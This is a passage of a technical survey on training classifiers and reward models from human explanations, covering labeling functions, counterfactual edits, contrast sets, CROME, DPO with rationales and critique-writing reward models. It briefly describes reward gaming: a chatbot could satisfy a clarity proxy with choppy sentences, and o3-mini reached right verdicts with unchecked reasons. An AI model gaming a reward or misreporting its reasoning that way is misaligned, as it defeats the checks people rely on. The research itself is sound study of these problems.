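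Words such as "usually" contain some of this information. Srivastava and colleagues ignored these words in 2017, but *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification* (Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell, 2018) used the difference between "usually" and "always" to train classifiers without labeled examples.

Rules can also repeat each other. Suppose two annotators give the same reason in different words, so that the function with an accuracy of 0.7 in the earlier example votes "not spam" twice. A model that assumes independent errors would lower the probability of spam from 72 to 52 percent, although there is no new evidence.

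Repetition can also distort the model's estimates of how accurate each function is. Ratner and colleagues describe a case with 10 functions. Five always vote together and are right half the time, while the other five make independent errors and are right 99 percent of the time. Because the first five always agree, the model estimates their accuracy at 100 percent and the accuracy of the other five at 50 percent.

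Snorkel can detect such correlations and allow for them. The researchers combined 125 functions that different people had written for the married-couples task and got an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual's functions. Similar correlations could arise if annotators all give the reason that is easiest to put into words, or if one language model applies every rule and makes similar mistakes each time.

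### Why "clearer" is harder

Some reasons don't translate into a program. In Srivastava and colleagues' 2017 study, about 25 percent of the statements went beyond what the formal language could express, such as the statement that certain emails came from "weird addresses". The system effectively ignored these statements.

"Clearer" is even harder to turn into a rule. A request for a password appears in particular words, but no particular words indicate clarity, which depends on the question and the reader. "Clearer" also compares two answers, so a rule has to examine both. A program would need to use something it can measure instead, such as which answer has shorter sentences.

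Testing the substitute on the original pair reveals very little, because a feature unrelated to clarity would favor the chosen answer about half the time. Developers should test it on many pairs for which annotators gave the same reason. Suppose the answer with shorter sentences is the one annotators called clearer in 14 of 20 pairs. An irrelevant feature would match the annotators' choices at least that often about 6 percent of the time. If developers tried 10 irrelevant features that were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would do so is about 45 percent, so they should test any successful feature again on new pairs.

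Even a good substitute can fail once a chatbot trains to satisfy it. The chatbot could satisfy the rule with short, choppy sentences that explain nothing. The researchers behind the search programs similarly say they still need to test whether pages stuffed with keywords can fool the programs.

A language model can compare the clarity of two answers directly, and reward models can train on annotators' written justifications without converting them into rules. But a model's judgments of clarity may differ from the annotator's. One annotator may mean that an answer uses fewer technical terms, and another that it puts the steps in a better order. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a system should prompt the person to explain any concept it can't express. If the annotator replies that the clearer answer "defines its technical terms", developers can check for that much more easily than for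 clarity.

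## Editing examples so that the right answer changes

An annotator who can't define "clearer" may still be able to make an unclear answer clearer. Comparing the two versions shows what the annotator meant, at least in that case. The edit has to be as small as possible, because any other change could also explain the new verdict.

Training on such edits made sentiment classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. For judging whether one sentence implies another, it worked no better than training on ordinary data, apparently because editors kept changing the same few things. In recent work, language models write the edits, and developers use them to train reward models. This has raised benchmark scores, but it also means that what counts as quality depends on a language model.

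### One review and its edit

Suppose a classifier scores a review by adding up the weights of its words, and it should give negative reviews a score of −1 and positive ones a score of 1. The only training example is a negative review, "a dull horror film". Many sets of weights fit this example, so training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each of the four words a weight of −1/4.

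An editor then makes the review positive by changing one word, which gives "a gripping horror film". Both versions contain "a", "horror" and "film", so these words can't explain why the scores should differ.

| Word | Weight after training on the original | Weight after training on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" | −0.25 | −1 |
| "gripping" | 0 | 1 |
| "horror" | −0.25 | 0 |
| "a" | −0.25 | 0 |
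| "film" | −0.25 | 0 |

Before the edit, the classifier would give "a touching horror film" a score of −0.75. Afterward the score is 0, so the classifier no longer counts the genre against the film. But it still doesn't treat "touching" as praise, because it learned only from the words the editor changed.

### Edited reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues found the same flaw in a real linear classifier, which treated "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. The online workers who reversed the sentiment had to keep the reviews coherent and change only what was necessary. One worker changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Another suggested sarcasm by putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic". The final dataset had 1,707 revised reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

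Their other task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. For each of the other two labels, workers made one new pair by revising only the premise and another by revising only the hypothesis, so every original pair led to four new ones. This gave 6,664 revised pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing.

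Workers took about four minutes to make each inference edit and about five minutes to edit each review. The researchers paid 65 cents per revision, plus 15 cents each time another worker checked an inference pair. The study cost $10,778 in total, or about 94 cents for every edit they kept.

The table shows accuracy in percent on original and revised movie reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
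|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The SVM trained only on original reviews did little better than guessing on the revised ones. Replacing half of the 3,400 original training reviews with revised ones lowered each model's score on original reviews by less than 2 points. It raised the SVM's score on revised reviews by 33 points and BERT's by 9.

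A model trained on edited reviews has an advantage when tested on reviews revised by the same editors, especially as BERT could tell revised reviews from originals 77 percent of the time. Tests on other kinds of text are fairer. Training with edits raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0 to 85.1 percent on Amazon reviews, from 79.3 to 82.9 percent on Twitter posts, and from 85.3 to 89.4 percent on Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and these three tests, training with edits did better in 14 of 15 comparisons.

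When two people edited the same review, their changes overlapped by only about 26 percent on average. An edit therefore shows one way to reverse the label, and there may be many others.

### Adding noise to the edited words

Reviews contain plenty of praise and criticism, so it isn't obvious why a classifier would use genre at all. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, answer this with a simple causal model. Suppose praise $x_1$ and genre $x_2$ have a common cause $z$, and the label $y$ depends only on praise:

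$$x_1=z+u_1,\qquad x_2=z+u_2,\qquad y=x_1+u_y.$$

If $z$ and the $u$ terms are independent with variance 1, a linear regression that measures praise exactly gives it a weight of 1 and genre a weight of 0. If it measures praise with an error of variance $v$, the weights become

$$w_1=\frac{3}{3+2v},\qquad w_2=\frac{v}{3+2v}.$$

With $v=1$, they are 0.6 and 0.2. Genre now helps because it carries some of the information about praise that was lost in the measurement. The researchers argue that a neural network trained on limited text also measures praise imperfectly. An editor who rewrites the praise and keeps the genre the same breaks the link between them, so genre stops being useful even when the measurement is poor.

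If this account is right, replacing the edited passages in the training reviews with random words should make a classifier less accurate, especially on unfamiliar text. Replacing the unedited passages instead should make it rely more on the edited ones, and so make it more accurate on unfamiliar text. The researchers tested both predictions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced every word in either the edited or the unedited passages.

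| Classifier and test | Edited words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, movie reviews | −11 | −10 |
| SVM, Yelp reviews | −28.7 | +1.5 |
| BERT, movie reviews | −18.4 | −16.1 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | −31.4 | −13.6 |

Noise in the edited words and noise in the unedited words had opposite effects on the SVM for Yelp reviews, as predicted. Both kinds harmed BERT, although noise in the unedited words did much less harm on Yelp. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used a model's attention or gradients to choose the words, which suggests that the editors supplied information those methods missed. The researchers call their analysis speculative because real text doesn't divide neatly into two variables.

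### No advantage on inference

Adding edited examples to the originals makes a dataset larger, so a fair test needs an equally large set of ordinary examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman made this comparison in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), using RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT. They trained it separately on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 original and edited inference pairs, on 8,300 ordinary pairs from the same source, and on just the 1,700 original pairs. They tested it on MNLI, a dataset with sentences from ten other sources.

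Adding edits to the 1,700 pairs improved accuracy, but 8,300 ordinary pairs worked just as well. Edited pairs repeat most of the original wording, and the edited dataset contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one. Other researchers had found that writing a new pair takes about as long as editing an old one. If that is true, Huang and colleagues see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data.

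The model trained with edits did worse on one test than the model trained on just the 1,700 original pairs. This test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, traced these failures to what editors leave unchanged. In one example, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor turns the true hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have worked. But because "two" appears in both versions, a model that learns from this pair treats the number as irrelevant, just as the movie classifier treated "horror" as irrelevant.

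To test this, they sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. The table shows percent accuracy on three kinds of edited pairs.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Each kind of edit improved results on edits of the same kind and worsened results on other kinds. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, however, edits that replaced words improved results on every kind of edit tested.

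Joshi and He also prove that incomplete edits can be worse than none. In their linear model, the real features and a spurious cue predict the label equally well in training, but the cue becomes random in testing. They measure error as the mean squared difference between the model's scores and those of an ideal model that ignores the cue. If all variances are 1, the error without edits is 0.17. Editing features that carry nine-tenths of the real signal reduces it to 0.03, but editing features that carry only a quarter raises it to 0.30.

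In practice, accuracy on MNLI rose as the researchers included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed at 1,400. Adding more edits of the usual mixture did not have the same effect. These edits beat ordinary pairs only in datasets of fewer than about 2,000 examples, and ordinary pairs did better in larger datasets. The benefit also depended on the model. Edits raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7 to 60.2 percent but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0.

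Editors also strengthened a spurious cue. Inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and negation words were more strongly associated with contradictions in the edited data than in the original pairs. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation word but no contradiction, accuracy was 55.7 percent after training with the edits and 63.3 percent after training without them.

Edits may have worked better for movie reviews because an editor has to change nearly every criticism in a negative review to make it positive, whereas changing a single word can make two sentences contradict each other.

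### What to ask editors for

Developers should therefore ask for several edits of the same example, each changing something different. If editors are told only to change as little as possible, many will make whichever change is quickest. For the pizza sentence, one edit could change the number of children, another what they are doing, and a third where they are. For a chatbot answer, one edit could correct a fact and another could make the answer more direct.

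Developers should also count the words that editors add under each label. If "not" appears mostly in contradictions, they can ask for edits that add "not" without creating one. Joshi and He suggest having a language model fill gaps in different parts of a sentence and asking people only to label the results. This would produce more varied edits, but people would no longer choose what to change, and that choice is part of the explanation.

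Edits helped mostly in small datasets, so developers should compare them with new examples that take the same time to collect before paying for thousands of edits.

### Edits as a test

Even if edits add little to training, they can expose errors that an ordinary test misses. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a dataset's builders also edit some of its test examples, usually so that the right answer changes. A contrast set consists of the edited versions of one example. A model is consistent on the set if it gets the original and every edited version right.

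The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets. Most edits took them one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits at that rate would take 17 to 50 hours. The table gives scores out of 100 for models that were strong at the time.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Sets with every answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
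| Arithmetic and counting in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Sentences about pairs of photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Grammatical structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited examples weren't simply harder. On movie reviews, people scored 94.3 on the originals and 93.9 on the edits.

The grammar test shows why consistency is worth measuring. The model had to decide which word a phrase modifies. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase modifies "ate", but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", it modifies "spaghetti". If the model's errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 30 percent of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It actually did so 17.3 percent of the time, because it tended to give the same answer for both versions, which made one right and the other wrong.

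A contrast set can show that a model relies on the wrong thing, but a perfect score doesn't prove that it relies on the right one, since nobody can write every possible edit. Gardner and colleagues advise against checking a model's answers while writing the edits, because the test would then focus on that model's weaknesses.

### Edits written by language models

Early programs edited examples poorly. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues tested four that rewrote positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive. On Amazon reviews, BERT reached 83.3 percent accuracy with human edits, 80.0 percent with the same amount of unedited data, and at most 78.4 percent with the programs' edits.

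In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) let a language model make larger edits so that the text would be more natural and varied. In some settings, these edits improved sentiment classifiers more than human edits did. This supports the view that variety matters, although larger edits make it harder to tell which change reversed the label.

Checking the edits helps too. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), training on checked edits raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8 to 74.6 percent. Training on edits from a prompt alone raised it to 68.7 percent. Two cruder editing methods slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary text.

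### Pairs that differ in one quality

Edits can also fill gaps in preference data. The toy-box comparisons, for example, couldn't separate size from color. An edited pair with a large blue box and a small blue one differs only in size, so preferring the large box raises the weight for size alone. If another pair has a large red box and a large blue one, labeling it a tie pushes the weight for redness toward zero.

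A tie's loss is the average of the losses for the two possible verdicts:

$$L_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.95 when they differ by 1.5.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use both kinds of pair. Their method, CROME (Causally Robust Reward Modeling), has four steps:

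1. A language model reads a question and lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as accuracy.
2. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one quality, or the chosen answer to make one quality worse, and tries to change little else. The better version counts as the preferred one.
3. The system also pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer is relevant, so their differences in length or style shouldn't matter.
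4. It keeps the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and trains on them together with the original comparisons.

Because of the third step, nobody has to list the spurious cues. Suppose making an answer more accurate also makes it longer. The shorter and longer versions can also be paired with an unrelated question and labeled a tie, which discourages the reward model from favoring length.

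The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench for Bradley–Terry reward models based on Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. RRM is an earlier method that adds comparisons unrelated to the question.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Difficult chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
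| Average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

The researchers tested three language models, each with two kinds of reward model. CROME had a higher average than RRM in all six cases, by 1.1 to 5.5 points, and scored higher on safety and reasoning every time. But it scored lower on ordinary chat in five cases and on difficult chat in three. A list of qualities may be more useful for safety and reasoning, where the right answer depends less on taste.

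CROME also beat the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of test in which the researchers changed the wording or format of the examples without changing their meaning. But its accuracy fell by 19.8 percent relative to the standard test, nearly as much as RRM's (21.5 percent), so most of its lead came from being more accurate to begin with.

Versions with ties did better than a version without them. However, the results don't show how much of the gain came from the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the edits, and the reward models may simply have learned from its judgment. With Gemma 3 27B as the editor, CROME still beat RRM, by 85.2 to 82.5 percent, but that editor is also larger than the models it helped train. A useful comparison would be to train on ordinary pairs labeled by the same editor.

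Some ties are more useful than others. The slope of the tie loss is $\tfrac12\tanh(\Delta/2)$, so a tie pulls two answers' scores together about nine times as strongly when they differ by 3 as when they differ by 0.2. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a method that trains a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper shows that under certain assumptions, when only the score gaps are available, choosing the ties with the largest gaps is the best strategy on average. In its experiments, selected ties reduced reliance on spurious cues as much as a larger number of randomly chosen ones.

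### Who decides which qualities matter

Kaushik and colleagues' editors decided for themselves what to change, but in CROME a language model decides. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 version of their paper, where they describe the qualities as ones that matter or that the model "deems" to matter. If the language model omits a quality that users care about, the reward model won't learn it from the new pairs, and the ties may even train it to use that quality less.

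Other methods require someone to name the spurious cues. Moya and colleagues' method requires a way to alter a cue without changing an answer's quality. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralizes features such as formatting and tone in the chosen answer, then measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes. For some users, though, tone is part of what makes an answer good.

Labeling such features as flaws can also overcorrect a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to disfavor the five features in their study. The models then agreed more with people about vagueness, jargon and length. But their rate of disagreement with people rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. Before this training, the models had favored lists no more than people did, and flattery less.

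Annotators could name the qualities instead. If an annotator says that an answer "guesses what I want", a language model could rewrite the answer to make a suggestion, and the annotator could say whether they now prefer it. Hwang and colleagues use the stated reason more directly, by projecting the reward onto it.

Even a correct list of qualities doesn't show how to weigh them against each other. In one of CROME's examples, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming. One rewrite adds explanation to make the answer more accurate, and another shortens it to make it more concise. Both count as better than the original, but finding out which one the user would prefer requires comparing the two rewrites with each other.

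## Written reasons in reward models for language models

Language models can also learn from annotators' written reasons without anyone turning them into rules or edits. The obvious method is to train a reward model to write the reason and then the verdict. In the cleanest test of this method, the model became slightly less accurate than one trained on verdicts alone. Newer methods let the model write its own critiques and use people's reasons to grade them, which has worked better. But they also rely on a stronger language model, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from people's reasons.

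### Several annotators for each comparison

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) released what they believe was the first open, general-purpose dataset of preferences with human-written reasons. Three to five annotators judged each pair of chatbot answers. They rated both answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then chose one of seven options and explained the choice in a text box. Six options ranged from "much better" to "slightly better" for either answer, with no option for a tie, and the seventh was that neither answer was valid.

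The instructions told annotators to value following the user's request most, then correctness, formatting and clarity, but gave little guidance on how to write the reasons. The reasons averaged about 100 words. When a language model classified them, 61 percent discussed correctness and 24 percent discussed length, but only 6 percent discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humor. Wang and colleagues credit their instructions with keeping annotators focused on substance. But some annotators may have been influenced by style and then given the reasons the instructions had suggested.

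Annotators often disagreed, with an agreement of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To get cleaner labels, the researchers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair. They dropped the 10 percent of pairs where even these judgments were far apart, and the 22 percent where they averaged to a tie. This left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation, with an agreement of 0.88. The filtering also removed the disputed comparisons, where reasons might have been most useful.

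### Writing the reason before the verdict

The researchers trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compare two answers. They trained one version to write a full reason and then a sentence naming the better answer, and another to name only the better answer. The table shows accuracy in percent on RewardBench.

| What the model learned to write | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
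|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Full reason, one per pair | 96.1 | 71.7 | 89.5 | 87.2 | 86.1 |
| Full reasons, up to three per pair | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| Only the sentence naming the better answer | 96.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 | 88.4 |
| Only the verdict | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

The gap between 88.1 and 90.0 is the best estimate of the effect of the reasons, because both models started from the same version of Llama and learned from the same comparisons. Most of the gap comes from questions about math and code, where the model that wrote reasons scored 6 points lower, but it scored 2 points higher on difficult chat, the category most like the training data.

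Wang and colleagues suggest that a model is better at working out an answer's strengths than people are at explaining them. The training method may also be partly responsible. Standard training gives every word the same weight, so when a reason is 100 words long, the model spends most of its training learning how annotators write and very little learning which answer they chose. Zaidan and Eisner had a similar problem and had to reduce the weight of highlights.

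The best model in the paper scored 94.1, but this is little evidence about the value of written reasons because the model differs in several other ways. It is a Bradley–Terry model, which writes no text, and none of the steps that produced its score used the written reasons. An ordinary model of this type scored 91.5. Counting a "much better" verdict three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one raised the score to 92.7. Starting from a model already trained on the helpfulness ratings raised it to 93.7, and exaggerating the changes that training had made to that model raised it to 94.1.

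Using up to three reasons per pair gave a score of 88.1, compared with 86.1 for one reason. Nearly all of the gain came from difficult chat. The researchers think a variety of arguments for the same verdict helps. But the model also trained on nearly four times as many reasons, so the gain could reflect more training, although a second pass through the data changed little in early tests.

They warn that their dataset is small and that annotators wrote in whatever form they liked, so a larger or more structured dataset could give a different result. They also used RewardBench scores to choose which version of each model to report, which makes small differences less reliable.

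### Adding the reason to the loss

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, found that written reasons helped a great deal, but a language model had written them. (A revised version of the paper is titled *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment*.) They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by how much more likely the chatbot has become to give it:

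$$s(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability given by the chatbot being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability given by a fixed copy made at the start of training, and $\beta$ is a constant.

By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a verdict and a reason together is the chance of the verdict times the chance of the reason given that verdict:

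$$P(A\succ B,\;r\mid x)=P(A\succ B\mid x)\;P(r\mid x,\,A\succ B).$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, which gives the training loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(s(A)-s(B)\big)-\gamma\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,\,A\succ B).$$

The comparison part is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The other part trains the chatbot to write the reason when told which answer was preferred. The chain rule implies $\gamma=1$, but Just and colleagues used $\gamma=2$ in their main experiments.

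In the example of the two answers about beef patties, the reason is "The second one guesses what I want; the first gives me ideas." Suppose that training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. The difference in scores is $0.1\times\log 4\approx 0.14$, so the chance of the right verdict is 53 percent and the comparison loss is 0.63. If the chatbot gives each of the reason's 12 words a probability of 0.5, the reason's loss is $2\times 12\times 0.69\approx 16.6$, and the total loss is about 17.3.

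If the chatbot then gets better at writing the reason, so that each word has a probability of 0.6, the total loss falls to 12.9, although the scores of the two answers haven't changed. A perfect verdict would have lowered it by only 0.63. The reason can affect the chatbot's answers only because the same network produces both. The loss doesn't force the answers to follow the reason, whereas some methods, such as Hwang and colleagues' method for robots, restrict what a reward may depend on.

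### A threefold saving, with shorter answers

Just and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small model by current standards, on up to 12,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, and used GPT-4o to judge the chatbots' answers. On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 comparisons to win 60 percent of the time against the chatbot it started from. With reasons, 3,000 were enough, hence the claimed threefold saving. With more data, the version trained with reasons won over 66 percent of the time. It also beat ordinary DPO in more than 60 percent of direct comparisons on both datasets.

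Training with reasons also made answers much shorter. The average answer was 82 percent shorter than with ordinary DPO on Orca and 37 percent shorter on UltraFeedback. Many of the reasons for preferring an answer were that it was concise or direct. GPT-4o, the judge, was asked which answer was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", so part of the advantage may come from teaching the chatbot to be concise.

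Other tests suggest that brevity isn't the whole explanation. The version with reasons also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, even after correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers. Its gains on short trivia questions were small. It answered 35.7 percent correctly after training on Orca, compared with 34.9 percent for ordinary DPO, and 33.1 percent after training on UltraFeedback, compared with 31.5 percent.

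The language model wrote each reason after being told which answer had won, so its reasons are post-hoc rationalizations and can't reveal what an annotator was thinking. In the experiment on the UltraFeedback dataset, the verdicts came from GPT-4's ratings, and language models also did the final evaluation.

Still, the content of the reasons mattered. When the researchers attached reasons to the wrong comparisons, the chatbot won less than 1 percent of the time against one trained on the original reasons. When they reversed the meaning of the reasons, it won 10 percent of the time. These results show that bad reasons can do serious harm. Comparing the chatbots trained on altered reasons with one trained using ordinary DPO would show more clearly how much good reasons help.

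The benefit also depended on the model. For Zephyr 7B, general reasons improved on ordinary DPO, but detailed ones did not at any weight from 1 to 10. On Orca, Mistral also learned faster from general reasons than from detailed ones, perhaps because a reason such as "it's more direct" applies to many comparisons.

### How informative a reason can be

To calculate how much a reason adds to the prompt and answers $S$, Just and colleagues reduce it to the answer it supports, $R$, and compare the uncertainty about the verdict $Z$ with and without it:

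$$I(Z;R\mid S)=H(Z\mid S)-H(Z\mid S,R).$$

$H$ is the uncertainty in bits. The table gives an example of each of the three cases: uninformative reasons (which support the winner only half the time), moderately informative reasons, and perfectly informative reasons.

| How often the reason supports the winner | Answers alone suggest even odds | Answers alone suggest 90 percent for one answer |
|---|---|---|
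| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.47 |

According to this analysis, reasons help most when a model is overconfident about what people prefer. Suppose it predicts that 90 percent of people would choose the first answer, but only 60 percent would. A perfect reason then provides 0.97 bits of information, about twice as much as the model's prediction implies.

This measure is weak because it ignores everything in a reason except which answer it supports. "The first answer is better" would count as perfectly informative, even though it only repeats the verdict. A language model that is given the winner can easily write reasons that always support it, so any real help from those reasons must come from what the model has already learned about good answers.

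The same paper offers a mathematical argument for the data saving. It limits the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data:

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2c^2K}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $c$ measures how much the loss can vary, and $K$ is a limit on how much information the model absorbs from its training data. If reasons reduced $K$ from 9 to 3, a third as many comparisons would give the same guarantee. The idea is that a model with good reasons has less need to memorize accidental details of the answers.

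However, the proof assumes that a model trained with reasons absorbs little from the answers beyond what the reason and verdict contain. This assumption is much of what the proof needs to establish, and the researchers only partly justify it. The proof also concerns a model that predicts the verdict from the reason, while their training method has the model predict the reason from the verdict.

### Reward models that write their own critiques

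A reward model can learn by trial and error which critiques lead to right verdicts, instead of imitating reasons. Reward models that write critiques are called generative reward models. They can score one answer or compare several, and can also suggest improvements, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). One of its examples, DeepSeek-GRM, writes out the principles behind its scores. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) found that giving reward models good critiques written by language models improved their accuracy and reduced the number of comparisons they needed.

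Many recent systems train with a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The reward model writes several critiques of the same pair, each ending in a verdict.
2. Each critique gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the annotators' and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
4. Training makes critiques with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

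If six of eight verdicts are right, the average is 0.75, so each right one gets 0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

This kind of training can improve accuracy without human-written reasons. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it on two small models and tested them on seven benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 62.9 to 65.9 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 63.1 to 67.4 percent for Gemma 3 12B.

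Reward models that write critiques don't always outperform those that only give a score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on seven benchmarks. RM-R1, which writes critiques and was trained on whether its verdicts were right, averaged 57.6 percent with 7 billion parameters and 70.4 percent with 32 billion. A scoring model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7 percent, and one with 70 billion averaged 71.8 percent. The models had different training data, but the results suggest that critique writing benefits more from a larger model.

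### Right verdicts with poor reasons

A verdict has only two possible values, so a model can often get it right without a good critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. One answer left out the name and exceeded the limit, and both people and models preferred the other. OpenAI's o3 gave these two faults as reasons. The smaller o3-mini praised the better answer for its emojis and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking whether the heading was true.

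To measure this, the researchers took people's reasons from HelpSteer3, a larger successor to HelpSteer2-Preference, and had a language model break them into checklists of separate points. They then counted how many of these points each of 19 language models included among its five main reasons. The best models covered only about 40 percent. The scores of o3 and o3-mini differed by almost half, although their verdicts were about equally accurate.

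*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF) found the same problem with a different measure. It counted a critique as flawed if its main arguments did not sufficiently match those given by humans. Flawed critiques accompanied 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44 percent of those from a small version of RM-R1.

These figures probably overstate the problem, because a model can give a good reason that the annotator didn't mention. It would help to know how often two annotators give the same reasons for the same verdict. The models are also old, and the latest ones may match people more closely.

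### Using human reasons to grade critiques

Both projects went on to use human reasons as part of the reward. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a critique with a wrong verdict gets no reward. If the verdict is right, the reward depends on how many human points the critique covers and how early it lists them. Suppose people gave four points, and the model's first and third points match two of them. The fraction of the model's points so far that match is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. The reward is the sum of these fractions divided by the number of human points, or $(1+\tfrac23)/4\approx 0.42$. If the matches came fourth and fifth, the reward would be $(\tfrac14+\tfrac25)/4\approx 0.16$.

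The resulting reward model was 87.1 percent accurate on RM-Bench and 82.0 percent on JudgeBench, about 3 and 7 points better than a model trained on verdicts alone. The share of its reasons that matched people's also rose from 25 to 37 percent.

RM-NLHF gives a correct verdict 1 point, plus a bonus if the critique's main arguments match the human ones closely enough. Most comparisons in preference data have no human critiques, so the system trains a second model to predict the bonus for those comparisons. Across seven benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 61.6 to 63.4 percent. A chatbot trained with this reward model won 52 percent of contests against one trained with a verdict-only reward model, and lost 39 percent. Its answers were also shorter.

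The human reasons also changed the model's critiques, which used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and generic praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

Li and colleagues use human critiques to teach a model what a good critique should cover. Their method, EnGRICH, has five steps:

1. A strong language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human critique into a list of key points.
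2. A small model learns to write such lists from the prompt and answers alone. Another learns to mark whether a critique gets each point right, gets it wrong or leaves it out.
3. The reward model writes eight critiques of each pair. Each right verdict earns 1 point, plus up to half a point for covering the list.
4. If all eight verdicts are wrong, the reward model revises one critique using the marked list. It isn't told the right verdict.
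5. The list writer keeps training on all the data, and earns more when its lists favor critiques with right verdicts.

If a critique gets $m$ points right, omits $u$ and gets $e$ wrong, its coverage score is

$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}.$$

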